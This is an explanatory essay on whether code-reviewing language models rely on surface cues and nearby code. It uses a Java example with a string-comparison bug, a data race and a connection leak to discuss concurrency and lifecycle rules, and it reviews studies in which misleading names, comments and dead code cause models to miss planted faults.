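# Whether code models reason locally and syntactically, and why concurrency and lifecycle rules are hard for them

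## What is claimed when people say that code models reason locally and syntactically?

A code model is a large language model that people use to write, explain or check program code. Programmers increasingly use such models for code review, in which someone other than the author checks a change for faults before it goes into service. Researchers and engineers often complain that the models judge code by how it looks and by the nearby lines. On this view, the models catch obvious mistakes but miss faults that depend on several threads, an object's lifetime or an unwritten agreement between two methods. In short, the complaint is that code models reason "locally and syntactically". The phrase combines three claims that can be true or false separately, and most researchers who publish something close to it assert only one of them.

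### Tokens, syntax and semantics

A program reaches a code model as text, which a tokenizer cuts into tokens such as keywords, brackets and parts of names. From that sequence the model computes which token is likely to come next, and its assessment of a piece of code is a series of such predictions. It does not run the code unless someone connects it to other tools. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) object that this treats code much like ordinary prose, and they suspect that a model's grasp of a program therefore varies from place to place in the file. In the usual design, however, an attention mechanism lets the computation at each token draw on every earlier token in the input, however far back, so the model is not confined to neighbouring lines. "Local" therefore describes a tendency that a model may or may not have,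 which only experiments can establish.

Syntax is the set of rules for which strings of symbols form a valid program. Semantics is what the program does when it runs. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with the expression 2+2, which yields 4 under the usual rules but 0 in a language where "+" means subtraction. A semantics-preserving edit changes a program's text but not its behaviour. Renaming a variable everywhere it occurs is usually such an edit, although it can break programs that look up names while they run. A surface cue is a feature that a semantics-preserving edit can alter, such as a name, a comment or a familiar-looking pattern.

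Strictly speaking, "syntactic" is the wrong word for much of this, because names and comments are written for human readers and matter little to a compiler's grammar. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses the term "lexical" information. Still, most people who call a model's reasoning syntactic mean that it relies on how the text looks.

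### One class, three faults

The Java class below reads orders from a database and handles them.

```java
class OrderFeed {
    private final DataSource source;
    private Connection connection;
    private int handled = 0;

    OrderFeed(DataSource source) { this.source = source; }

    void start() throws SQLException {
        connection = source.getConnection();
    }

    List<Order> load() throws SQLException {
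        return Order.readAll(connection);
    }

    void handle(Order order) {
        handled++;
        if (order.status() == "PAID") {
            order.ship();
        }
    }

    int handled() { return handled; }

    void stop() throws SQLException { connection.close(); }
}
```

Another file contains the code that uses it:

```java
feed.start();
for (Order order : feed.load()) {
    pool.submit(() -> feed.handle(order));
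}
pool.close();   // waits until every task has finished
feed.stop();
```

The comparison with "PAID" is a bug because == in Java tests whether two strings are the same object in memory. A status read from the database is a different object from the "PAID" in the source code even when the letters match, so paid orders fail to ship. The bug can escape testing because the comparison succeeds if the status comes from the same literal elsewhere in the program. "Compare strings with equals()" is a local rule, meaning that a reader can see a violation within one line or one method.

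The counter, however, has a data race: two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes, and nothing determines which access happens first. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. Oracle's *Chapter 17. Threads and Locks*, part of the Java specification, describes threads as working independently on objects in a shared main memory. The pool in the calling code keeps several threads and gives each of them orders to handle. The statement handled++ looks like one step, but a tutorial page at Duquesne University breaks such an increment into three: fetch the value, add one, and store the result. Two threads can both fetch 7 and both store 8, so the count misses an order. Programmers call each possible ordering of the threads' steps an interleaving.

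A lock would fix that order, because only one thread can hold it at a time and the others have to wait. As Oracle explains, putting the keyword "synchronized" in front of a method makes each call take the object's lock before the body runs and release it afterwards. With that keyword on handle(), no two threads could increment the counter at once.

A lifecycle rule governs the order in which a program may create, use and release an object. Here, start() opens the database connection and stop() closes it, so the rule requires a stop() after every successful start(), on every path. The code breaks this rule only when load() throws an exception, because the calling code then never reaches stop() and the connection stays open. If enough connections stay open, the database refuses new ones. An object's typestate is the state that determines which operations it allows, in this case open or closed.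 Languages such as C, where programmers release memory by hand, also have the opposite fault, use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released.

Both of these faults break a non-local rule, meaning a rule whose violations can be detected only with facts from other methods, files, threads or documents. Both also involve an implicit contract, which is an assumption in one piece of code about another that is not stated anywhere in the code. The method handle() works correctly only if one thread at a time calls it, and start() and stop() work correctly only if the caller always calls stop(), whatever happens. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) gives a smaller example, a helper function that reads four bytes without checking that four bytes are there. The function is safe if every caller has already checked, but the source doesn't state that requirement.

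### Three claims in one phrase

The surface-cue claim is that a model's verdict follows how code looks rather than how it behaves when the two conflict. For example, renaming the counter to safeHandled, or writing "thread-safe" in a comment above handle(), leaves the data race in place. If a model reported the race before such an edit but not after, that counts for the claim. It counts against the claim if the verdict stays the same across many such edits, or changes no more often than it does when the same question is repeated. Haroon and colleagues reason that a model that tracks behaviour should change its answer when an edit alters that behaviour and keep its answer otherwise. Since odd names might merely confuse a model, Shen and colleagues also check whether its answers move towards the meaning a misleading name suggests.

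*Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes models that rely on a cue other than names: they treat code as safe because it contains a safety check, without working out whether the check does anything. In the paper's example, a function caps a number at the size of an array, but only when a certain configuration flag is on. When the flag is off, an oversized number passes through unchanged. The relevant code is only a few lines long, so a model that calls it safe because of the check is following a surface cue rather than lacking context from another file.

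Some reliance on cues is sensible. Good names usually describe code accurately, and human programmers rely on them too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which programmers formed false first impressions from misleading landmarks in code. So the claim is a serious criticism only where a model keeps following a cue even though the code contradicts it.

The nearby-code claim is that a model's answer depends on the lines around the point in question, even when the input includes decisive lines elsewhere. To test this on the example, one would supply both files and ask whether the counter is safe, then replace the pool with a plain loop on one thread and ask again. The right answer changes even though the code in OrderFeed is identical. A model that gives the same answer both times is neglecting the caller. If its answer changes correctly with the caller, that is evidence against the claim.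 The effect of distance needs to be tested separately, because a model might handle a caller twenty lines away well but handle the same caller badly after ten thousand lines of other code.

A model often fails such a question simply because nobody supplied the other file. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this problem. Its opening example is a short C function that takes a pointer from a structure's field `a`, fills the structure with zeros and returns the first number the pointer leads to. The function always returns zero if the field is an array inside the structure, but may not if the field is itself a pointer to memory elsewhere. The structure's definition is missing, so we can't say whether the function always returns zero without assuming a definition.

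Liu and colleagues call each way of filling in the missing code a completion, and the set of completions one admits a completion model. A report that a bug can occur is correct if at least one admissible completion produces the bug, while a guarantee that it never occurs must hold in all of them. They apply this to an AI-generated report sent to cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. The report warned that copying a string could overflow a 40-byte buffer. The code checks the string's length just before copying it, which is enough if the unseen function that made the string terminates it properly and returns its true length. The real cURL keeps both of these implicit contracts. The report is therefore wrong if every admissible completion must keep them, but correct if any completion that compiles is admissible, including one that breaks them.

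If a model never received a file, we can't know whether it would have used it. Failures on isolated functions, which are common in this literature, are therefore weak evidence at best for the nearby-code claim. The cURL case also complicates the surface-cue claim. A reader infers that the variable randlen holds the length of randstr partly from the names, and may have little else to go on when the definition isn't visible. Shen and colleagues allow for this by leaving names from outside the snippet unchanged in their standard test.

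The rule-gap claim is that models fail more on non-local rules than on local ones. It is the claim that matters most to anyone choosing a reviewer. Evidence for it would be that models given every relevant file have lower recall (the share of real faults that a checker reports) on faults like the counter and the connection than on faults like the string comparison. An evaluation must also count false positives (reports of faults that don't exist), because a model that reports every counter as a data race has perfect recall on races but is useless. Equal performance on both kinds of rule would count against the claim, as would a gap that disappears when the faults being compared differ only in where the evidence lies.

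*MetaLint* (Naik, Baghel and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models to check coding practices, contrasts rules that a tool can enforce from surface cues with rules that need context. A static analyser, a conventional tool that checks code without running it, can flag a string that looks like a password. It has more trouble with Python's random.choice, which is harmless in a game but insecure for generating a password. Judging that call requires knowing what the code is for, and that information may well be on the next line. Needing context and being non-local overlap but are not the same, and an experiment that mixes them will not show clearly which one makes a rule hard.

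People who make this claim usually say that models miss races and leaks because they follow cues and nearby code. Evidence that models do worse on concurrency and lifecycle rules than on other rules doesn't establish that cause. Races and leaks may be harder for every reviewer, human or machine, because finding them requires considering more facts and more possible orders of events. They may also be rarer in the code that models learn from.

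### Who makes the claims, and who rejects them

The surface-cue claim has the longest published record. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) described a model that seemed to predict the results of running code from "previously observed patterns" without understanding the code. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) describes the risk that answers reflect "pattern recognition over code syntax rather than genuine semantic understanding". Haroon and colleagues write more bluntly of "LLMs' reliance on surface-level code cues". However, they planted single-line faults in single-file programs, so their work cannot support the rule-gap claim.

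Shen and colleagues make this claim most carefully. They define "lexical overemphasis" as disproportionate sensitivity to names while the relevant program structure stays fixed. They say that dependence on names is "not a binary attribute", and they do not want models to ignore names. Their phrase "current LLMs" should be read with caution, since the large models they tested date from 2024. Thimmaiah and colleagues write that models "often rely on pretrained lexical associations", but their evidence comes from languages with unfamiliar rules supplied in the prompt. In ordinary Java the learned meaning of "+" is correct, so a model could fail their test and still review Java competently.

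The claim that models rely on nearby code is worded less consistently. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* (2026), written by an engineer, blames trouble with an old, very large codebase on information that "wasn't locally visible". *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), on fitting borrowed code into a new program, faults the model Qwen3 for accepting a plausible condition without "the necessary cross-context reasoning" about what a called function returns. Li and colleagues come closest to combining the local and syntactic claims when they write that models "fixate on surface-level code features, missing the critical dependencies" that decide what a program does. They are describing models given a simple prompt, and they propose a structured procedure as the remedy, so they do not present the weakness as unfixable.

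*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) argues that language models of code "can learn to represent the formal semantics of programs" from next-token prediction alone. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) also concludes that models learn code semantics. Both papers contradict the idea that such models can process code only as text. They don't rule out the claim that models rely on surface cues, because a model may represent what a program does and still give too much weight to a misleading name when it answers.

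The most direct denial comes from Anthropic, which sells a code-scanning product called Claude Code Security. Anthropic advertises it as working through a program "the way a human security researcher would", and says on its *Claude Security* page that the product reasons about "how data flows across files", which contradicts the claim that models reason locally. These product descriptions state Anthropic's position but are not evidence for it. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It accepts that models are "capable of reasoning about code semantics" but lists capturing the complete behaviour of a large real project among the major unsolved challenges. Someone who holds that view can reject most of the claim that models rely on surface cues and still expect a model to miss the open connection in OrderFeed.

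## Why do concurrency and lifecycle rules need facts that a single method does not show?

A reviewer can miss the open connection or the miscounted orders because no single method of OrderFeed contains either fault. To see them, a reader needs the calling code and must work out which sequences of events it allows. People, models and static analysers all face that work, and for threads we can quantify it.

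### Two threads and one counter

Of the three steps in an increment, only the load and the store touch shared memory, so we can ignore the addition. Suppose the counter stands at 7 and threads A and B each handle one order. Each thread loads before it stores, which leaves six interleavings:

| Order of steps | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|
| A loads, A stores, B loads, B stores | 9 |
| A loads, B loads, A stores, B stores | 8 |
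| A loads, B loads, B stores, A stores | 8 |
| B loads, A loads, A stores, B stores | 8 |
| B loads, A loads, B stores, A stores | 8 |
| B loads, B stores, A loads, A stores | 9 |

Four of the six orders lose an update, but the six are not equally likely. One thread usually finishes both steps before the other starts, so a test can pass thousands of times on faulty code.

If one thread takes n steps and another takes m, their steps can interleave in (n+m)!/(n!m!) ways. Each thread's steps keep their order, so an interleaving is a choice of which n of the n+m positions go to the first thread. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The course notes *Introduction to Concurrency* extend the count to more threads, and four threads of four steps each can interleave in 63,063,000 ways. The notes advise programmers to think in constraints, such as "this load always comes before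 that store", instead of listing orders.

The newsletter essay *What makes concurrency so hard?* (Computer Things, 2024) attributes the difficulty to the number of possible states rather than to the human brain, since people handle concurrent events well enough to drive a car. In its example, a program has 20,000 reachable states, so someone who reasons correctly about 99.9% of them still misses 20.

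The raw count overstates the work, however, because many orders pass through the same states, as the essay acknowledges. If eight of the ten steps in each thread touch only private data, all 184,756 orders reduce to the six rows of the table. Malkis's *Reachability in Parallel Programs Is Polynomial in the Number of Threads* proves the stronger result that, with a fixed amount of memory, the work of finding bugs grows only polynomially as threads are added. Real programs have a great deal of memory, so the theorem doesn't make them easy to check, but it does undercut the common claim that the number of threads alone makes the problem grow exponentially.

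### Happens-before

Java has a rule for reasoning about order without listing interleavings. One action happens before another if a chain of guaranteed orderings leads from the first to the second. *Scalable Thread-Safety Analysis of Java Classes with CodeQL* (Jåtten, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2025) lists the links that can form this chain. Within a thread, each step happens before the next. Releasing a lock happens before any later acquisition of the same lock. Writing a "volatile" field, which threads can use to signal to each other, happens before any later read of it. Further rules cover the initial values of fields. Two accesses to an ordinary field conflict if at least one is a write, and a data race is a pair of conflicting accesses that no chain connects.

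In OrderFeed, no chain leads from thread A's store to thread B's load. Adding "synchronized" to handle() creates one, because A stores and then releases the lock before B takes the lock and loads. The increments can then happen in only two orders, and both give 9. But the class also has a method handled(), which returns the count without taking the lock. If a thread calls it while the pool is still working, that read races with the writes. A reader who looks only at handle() sees a correct lock and can't tell that another method bypasses it.

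A missing happens-before chain can also do more damage than the table suggests. Without one between two operations, the Java virtual machine may reorder them, according to the SEI's guidance for programmers. *The Java Memory Model*, by Manson, Pugh and Adve, describes Java's guarantee that a program without data races behaves as if its threads took turns, one step at a time. A program with a race has no such guarantee and can produce results that no interleaving of its threads could produce. Lecture slides from the University of Washington therefore warn students against data races even where every interleaving they can think of is correct.

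A program without data races can still be wrong. Suppose handle() loaded the count through one synchronized method, added one, and stored the result through another. Every access would hold the lock, so there would be no data race. But thread B could still load between A's load and A's store, and the same four orders would lose an update. A reader has to know that the programmer meant the load and the store to happen as one step.

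Ramalingam (2000), in *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can be both context-sensitive and synchronization-sensitive for all concurrent programs, even when answering the simplest questions. A context-sensitive analysis matches each return from a method to the call it came from, so it doesn't confuse one caller with another. A synchronization-sensitive analysis respects exactly the orderings that locks and similar statements impose. Intuitively, combining them is impossible because each thread keeps a stack of unfinished calls, and two stacks that can coordinate are enough to simulate any computer.

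This result means that no general checker, however it is built, can give exact answers for every possible program. On some programs it will miss faults, raise false alarms or fail to answer. Reps's *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis* proves a similar result about tracing which values depend on which, so the limit isn't peculiar to threads. Neither result shows how hard a particular forty-line class is to check, so this limit doesn't excuse a reviewer who misses the counter.

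### What real concurrency bugs need

Most real concurrency bugs involve few threads and short sequences of events, so sheer numbers don't explain why they are hard. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) examined 105 bugs from the database MySQL, the web server Apache, the browser suite Mozilla and the office suite OpenOffice. For each bug, they looked for the smallest set of memory accesses whose order guarantees that it appears. Of the 105 bugs, 101 needed no more than two threads. The 31 deadlocks, in which threads wait forever for locks or other resources, were simpler still, and seven needed only one thread.

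Lu and colleagues' tables also support the widely repeated figure that 92% of the bugs need at most four accesses. It combines 67 of the 74 bugs that were not deadlocks with 30 of the 31 that were (for deadlocks, they count acquisitions and releases of resources). They conclude that testers could try every order within small groups of accesses instead of every order of the whole program. Two threads of 500 accesses each can interleave in a 300-digit number of ways, but there are only about 41 billion ways to pick four of the thousand accesses.

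Forty-one billion is still a lot, and the small numbers can be misleading because they describe a bug that someone has already understood. A reviewer starts without knowing which four accesses matter, and in several of the bugs that Lu and colleagues illustrate, those accesses are in different files. In one Mozilla bug, a thread starts a disk read, sets a flag to mark the read as pending, and waits for the flag to clear. A function in another file clears the flag when the read finishes. If the disk is fast enough, the function clears the flag before the thread sets it, and the thread waits forever. The programmers fixed this by swapping two lines. The bug occurs when just two writes happen in the wrong order, but to find it a reader must open both files and consider whether a disk could be that fast.

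Concurrency rules depend on what the programmer intended as well as on which code accesses a variable. Lu and colleagues classify 51 of the 74 bugs that were not deadlocks as atomicity violations, where a programmer assumed that nothing could come between several steps, and 24 as violations of an intended order (three bugs count as both). Of the 74 bugs, 25 involved more than one variable. One of these, also from Mozilla, involves a piece of text, an offset into it and a length. These make sense only if they change together, but the variables' declarations don't show that.

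Lu and colleagues searched bug databases for words such as "race" and "deadlock" and kept reports with a clear explanation and a fix. This excluded bugs too complex for anyone to diagnose, so the small numbers are probably lower than they would be for all concurrency bugs. The researchers also warn against generalising from four applications written in C and C++.

A much newer study of different software found almost the same result. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 bugs fixed between 2019 and 2023, and 197 of them needed at most two threads. The thread count excludes interrupts, which are hardware signals that make the processor pause its current work and run a handler. Of the 200 bugs, 55 appear only when an interrupt arrives, so a reader who considers only the threads will miss part of what causes them.

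A typical bug is small, but reviewers miss it because its parts are scattered and it often breaks a rule that nobody wrote down. The number of possible interleavings explains why nobody can test or read them all, but it does little to explain why reviewers miss a typical bug.

### The same class, correct or faulty

OrderFeed counts correctly when a single thread calls it but can miscount when several do, so whether the class is correct depends on whether several threads may call it. A class is thread-safe if it behaves correctly when several threads use it in any order, without extra precautions by the callers. In Java, programmers can document this promise by marking the class with the annotation @ThreadSafe.

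Jåtten and colleagues used the annotation as their specification. They gave three properties that together guarantee that a class has no data races:

- **No escaping.** Every field is private, so that other classes can reach it only through the methods.
- **Safe publication.** Every field starts with Java's default value, or is final (set once and never changed), or is volatile. No thread can then see a half-built object.
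- **Correct synchronization.** Whenever two accesses to a field conflict, both hold the same lock.

Suppose someone marked OrderFeed as @ThreadSafe. Its fields are all private, source is final, and connection and handled start at Java's defaults of null and zero. But the class lacks the synchronization it needs for the counter and for the connection, which start() writes and load() reads without a lock. In our program, a single thread calls start(), load() and stop() in turn, so the connection never races. A warning about the connection would therefore be irrelevant to this program, even though the class isn't thread-safe.

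The researchers wrote the properties as queries for CodeQL, a static analyser that treats code as a database, and ran them on 1,000 popular Java projects. A harder case from their paper shows why such a check has to look beyond a single method. A private method writes a field without taking a lock, but its only caller, a public method, takes the lock first. Read alone, the private method looks faulty. The query accepts it because it traces every public route to the field and finds that each one takes the lock. If someone later added a public method that called the private one without taking the lock, the class would become faulty even though the line that writes the field hadn't changed.

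The queries raised 3,893 alerts, of which 3,209 concerned synchronization. Jåtten and colleagues inspected 1,024 alerts by hand and judged 110 to be false positives, mostly because the code used kinds of lock or thread-safe classes that the queries didn't cover. One unprotected field can set off dozens of alerts, so the total is not a count of separate bugs. An alert also doesn't prove that a race exists. The theorem guarantees that a class with all three properties is free of races, but a class that lacks one of them may be free of races too. For example, a public field that never changes after construction breaks the first property but causes no race. The researchers sent five alerts to the projects concerned. Developers answered all five, and one report led to a discussion about restructuring the code.

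The study's queries finished within two minutes on more than 99% of the projects, so a machine can check the contract quickly once someone has stated it. But few classes state one. Of 3,632,865 classes, only 1,992 carried the annotation, about one in 1,800, and 929 of the 1,000 projects had none. Many of the other classes are never used by more than one thread. For those that are, a reviewer has to infer the contract from the rest of the program.

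### The life of an object

Lifecycle rules look simpler, because a small diagram can express the whole rule. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Errors, Constructing Fixes*, describe three memory faults in C as typestate automata, in which each operation on an object moves it from one state to the next. Merged and slightly simplified, their automata look like this:

```
unallocated --allocate------> live
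live        --use-----------> live
live        --free----------> released
live        --program exits-> ERROR: memory leak
released    --use-----------> ERROR: use-after-free
released    --free----------> ERROR: double free
```

The database connection in OrderFeed follows much the same path: start() makes it live, load() uses it and stop() releases it. If load() throws an exception, the connection stays live, which is the leak shown in the diagram.

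If a caller runs start() twice, the second connection replaces the first in the field. The first stays open, but no variable points to it, so stop() can never close it. A reader must track each connection object separately, because the name "connection" refers to a different object after the second call. Calling load() after stop() corresponds to use-after-free, although Java reports an error where C might silently read whatever now occupies the memory. Calling stop() twice corresponds to a double free, but Java's database interface treats closing a closed connection as harmless, so anyone who applied the C automaton unchanged would report a false bug.

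The diagram has only three states and is easy to learn. It is harder to establish which operations reach a given object, and in what order, on every path through the program. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which one function allocates a block of memory through a wrapper, another frees it, and a third continues to use it. The path from allocation to error runs through six functions, and a correct repair changes the code in three places. The words "allocate" and "free" might not appear in any of these functions, because programmers wrap these operations in functions they name themselves.

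Threads make this worse, because the order of operations on an object then depends on how the threads interleave. In OrderFeed, pool.close() waits for every task before feed.stop() closes the connection. If the code called pool.shutdown() instead, which returns without waiting, feed.stop() could close the connection while tasks were still running. That would do no harm today, because handle() never uses the connection. But if someone later added an ordinary-looking line to handle() that records each shipment in the database, a task could try to use the connection after it had closed, which is both a concurrency bug and a lifecycle bug.

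Bugs that involve both concurrency and lifecycle are common in the Linux kernel. Of the 88 bugs that Gong and colleagues found in device drivers, 61 arose in code that manages a device's state, often because two opposing operations, such as registering a device and removing it, ran at the same time. They also cite an earlier study in which concurrency caused nearly 42% of 949 use-after-free bugs in Linux drivers.

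### Calls that appear nowhere in the program

The calls discussed so far appear somewhere in the code, but on Android they often don't. An activity is the component behind one screen of an app, and its programmer writes methods that the system calls as the screen appears and disappears. Android Developers' *The activity lifecycle (Views)* lists six core ones: onCreate, onStart, onResume, onPause, onStop and onDestroy. An app can define all six without calling any of them.

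Suppose an activity used a class like OrderFeed, calling feed.start() in onStart() and feed.stop() in onDestroy(). When the user switches to another app and comes back, Android calls onStart() a second time without calling onDestroy() in between. The second connection overwrites the first, which stays open. CommonsWare's *Activity Lifecycles* gives a rule that prevents this, "stick to the pairs": whatever onStart() sets up, onStop() should clean up, and likewise for onCreate() with onDestroy() and onResume() with onPause(). A reader who knows the rule can spot the mistake within one file, but one who doesn't could study every line of the app and never find it, because the order of the calls is set by Android and doesn't appear in the app's code.

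The order of calls between two screens is even easier to get wrong. When activity A opens activity B, according to course notes from the University of Miami, A's onPause() runs first, then B's onCreate(), onStart() and onResume(), and only then A's onStop(). If A saves the user's work in onStop() and B reads it in onCreate(), B gets the old version. *APEX* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated testing of Android apps, uses the same situation to show that simple analysis of an app's code can't recover these calls. It lists A's onStop() before B's onCreate(). If the list is meant as a sequence, even specialists got the order wrong.

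When a user turns a phone on its side, Android by default destroys the activity and builds a new one for the new screen shape. Any value that the app kept only in a field goes back to its default. In *Robotic-supported Data Loss Detection in Android Applications*, Freitas, Miranda and Iyoda (2026) built a motorised holder that rotates a real phone, and compared the screen before and after. They found 341 cases of lost data in a sample of 77 apps, and developers confirmed about nine in ten of their reports. The fault in such a case is that the code to save the value is missing.

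### Contracts between pieces of code

Most of these faults involve a precondition, which is something a caller must make true before a call, such as "hold the lock first" or "call start() before load()". Gong and colleagues describe a kernel function that was correct as long as interrupts were off when it ran. Its developers assumed they always would be, but on one seldom-used path they were on. An interrupt handler could then try to take a lock that the interrupted thread already held, and the processor would deadlock.

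If the language allows it, a programmer can write a precondition into the code. Flanagan's lecture slides *Types for Race Freedom* describe a type system for Java in which "requires this" after a method's name means that the caller must hold the object's lock. A checker can then enforce this non-local rule one method at a time, by assuming the lock is held when it examines the method's body and confirming that it is held at each call.

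Flanagan's checker sometimes rejects safe code because it treats two locks as the same only if the program spells them the same way. If a program sets q equal to p, locks q and then calls a method on p, the checker rejects the call even though the program holds the right lock. The checker compares spelling because whether two expressions name the same object is undecidable in general. A formal tool can therefore also change its verdict after an edit that preserves the program's meaning. The designers chose to have the checker reject some safe code so that it would not accept unsafe code.

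Ownership is the duty to release a resource. A C function that returns a pointer may pass that duty to its caller or keep it, and its declaration can look identical either way. Java has the same ambiguity with connections. The call Order.readAll(connection) in OrderFeed does not show whether readAll() closes the connection. If it does, the first load() works and the second fails. Copying can also cause ownership errors. In the example from Cheng and colleagues, a structure holds a pointer to a separate block of data. Copying only the pointer leaves two structures sharing one block, and releasing the block through either structure leaves the other pointing to freed memory. A correct repair has to copy the data itself.

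Authors can spare their readers much of this work. Java's try-with-resources statement opens a resource at the top of a block and closes it however the block ends, including by an exception. If OrderFeed used it, readers could see the connection open and close in one place. Instead, OrderFeed opens the connection in start() and closes it in stop(), so readers have to check another file to see whether it gets closed. The same lifecycle rule can therefore be local in one program and non-local in another. This matters for the rule-gap claim because a test that sorts faults by type, such as leaks and string comparisons, doesn't necessarily sort them by where the evidence lies.

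### What people and conventional tools miss

Skilled programmers make mistakes fixing these faults even after someone has pointed them out. Lu and colleagues examined the patches for their 57 Mozilla bugs and found that 17 of the bugs had received at least one faulty patch before the correct one. Of the 23 faulty patches, six made the bug rarer without removing it, five introduced a new concurrency bug and twelve introduced another kind of bug. The programmers who wrote these patches knew that a bug existed and roughly where it was, which is more than a reviewer usually knows.

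In the Linux kernel, concurrency bugs survived for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 days for kernel bugs of all types, though Gong and colleagues could date only 104 of the 200 bugs they studied. Long survival doesn't prove that the code is hard to read, because nobody has a reason to look for a bug that rarely causes a visible failure. Only 7.5% of the bugs came with a way to reproduce them.

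The researchers could tell how 85 of the bugs were found. Developers found 56 through review, in-house testing or debugging, automated testing tools found the other 29, and static analysers found none. This is weaker evidence against static analysers than it seems, because the sample contains only bugs that reached the main version of Linux and would exclude any that an analyser caught earlier. Still, it is hard to argue from these records that conventional tools are enough to control the problem.

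One reason is that an analyser can't check code that it doesn't know will run. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 analysers on 1,000 Android apps and extracted each tool's call graph, a map of which methods call which. They then ran each app for five minutes with random input and logged the methods that executed. The call graphs lacked 61% of those methods on average, and 40% in the best case. The random input reached only about 8% of the methods in an average app, so these percentages describe only that part of the code. Tools that built more precise call graphs tended to miss more methods.

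In the paper's opening example, an app starts a background task by calling execute(), and Android responds by running another of the app's methods, doInBackground(), on a separate thread. No line in the app connects the two methods. An analyser without a model of this Android mechanism treats doInBackground() as code that never runs, so it will not report a data race there, even one that would be obvious to someone who knew about the second thread.

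## Do models change their answer when only the look of the code changes?

It is unfair to blame a model for missing a race when the calling code is absent. To test whether models rely on surface cues, researchers therefore use self-contained programs and change either how a program looks or what it means.

An edit that doesn't change what the code does, such as renaming the counter in OrderFeed, shouldn't change the model's verdict. Researchers can also keep the code the same and change its meaning, for example by telling the model that "+" now means subtraction. The right answer then changes, and a model that still gives the old answer is relying on the symbol's usual meaning.

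Stability alone proves little, because a model that calls every program correct will never change its verdict, so experimenters also count right answers. *SCRBench* (2026) tests changes to the code's look and changes to its behaviour in one task. The model sees a chain of edits and has to say whether the chain alters the program's behaviour and, if so, which edit does.

### A fault found, then missed

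Haroon, Gill and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment with semantics-preserving edits. They first published it as *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* and later revised it with newer models. The revised version uses 637 Python and 670 Java programs, averaging about 250 lines, each with a description of what it should do. They plant one fault in a program: a loop that runs one step too many or too few, a return statement in the wrong place, an "and" swapped for an "or", or a wrong arithmetic operator. They then give a model the program and the description and ask which line is faulty. They discard any program in which no model finds the fault, since the description may be too vague.

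When a model does find the fault, the researchers edit the program and ask the same model again in a fresh conversation. They use six kinds of edit:

- dead code, which never runs or has no effect
- misleading comments
- misleading variable names
- functions in a different order (Java only)
- misleading comments and names together
- misleading comments, names and dead code together

Ten models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were tested on 750,013 tasks. After a model had located a fault, it missed the same fault in 78% of cases when an edit changed only the look of the code.

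Misleading variable names did the least harm. Models still located 29% of the faults with them, compared with 26% with misleading comments and 20% with dead code. Reordering functions cut accuracy by 83%, although it adds nothing to the program. In one case, the fault was in the line that moves a simulated car vertically. The researchers added an unreachable block with a function for debugging sensor readings, and the model identified a logging call inside that block as the fault.

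A fault's position in the program also affected whether models found it. In the first version of the study, 60% of the faults that models located were in the first quarter of the program and 13% were in the last. Those shares partly depend on where the researchers planted the faults, but in the revised version the success rate was lowest in the last quarter for all four kinds of fault. Newer versions of the same models improved only slightly, by 1.8% for Gemini and an average of 1.0% for Claude.

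Haroon and colleagues illustrate the effect with GPT-4o and the N-Queens puzzle, where the goal is to find every way to place N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another. Their program fills the board column by column from the left, and a helper function checks each new square against the queens already placed. A planted fault ends the lower-left diagonal check one row early. On a four-by-four board, a queen in the bottom-left corner attacks the square diagonally above it, but the faulty check skips the bottom row and accepts that square.

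GPT-4o found the line with the planted fault. The researchers then renamed the main function from `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens`, renamed the board `final_result`, and added a comment saying that the function checks how many queens are on the board. After these changes, GPT-4o incorrectly identified a different line, `result.append(list())`, as the faulty one.

The example is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o missed the planted fault, but it seems to have found another real one, which earns no credit under the scoring. The line it blamed should save a finished board, but as printed it saves an empty list, so every solution would come out blank.

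### How much of the 78% comes from the edits?

Haroon and colleagues also applied each edit between one and eight times to the same program. Each extra application cost only about one percentage point in Java and two in Python, which seems hard to square with a loss of 78%. The figures fit because the retests include only faults that the model had already found, so the starting score is 100% by construction:

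| | Before any edit | After one edit | After eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 100% | 15.8% | 8.6% |
| Python | 100% | 42.9% | 29.3% |

In Java, 84 points disappear at the first retest, and the next seven edits together remove only seven more.

One explanation for the sharp drop is that any edit throws the model off. Another is that many of the first successes were lucky. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right line on each attempt, whatever the fault. It finds about 30% of the faults in the first round. If we ask again about only those faults, without changing the code, it misses about 70% of them. A model that always finds certain faults and never finds the others would miss none on the second attempt. Real models are somewhere in between, and only a rerun on unedited code would show where. Haroon and colleagues report no such rerun.

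Their first-round scores put a rough limit on how much of the loss could be luck. Averaged over models and fault types, the models found about a quarter of the faults in each language. Luck alone shouldn't push the second score below that, because the faults a model found once are, if anything, the easier ones. The Java score after one edit is well below a quarter, so the edits must have hurt performance there. The Python score is above a quarter, so much of the initial loss could be luck, although the further decline from one edit to eight suggests that edits matter in Python too.

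Unlike Haroon's experiment, *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compares each model's success rate over ten attempts at the original bug with its rate over ten attempts at the edited version, using a separate chat for each attempt. A model that succeeds six times out of ten on both versions is unreliable for reasons other than the edit.

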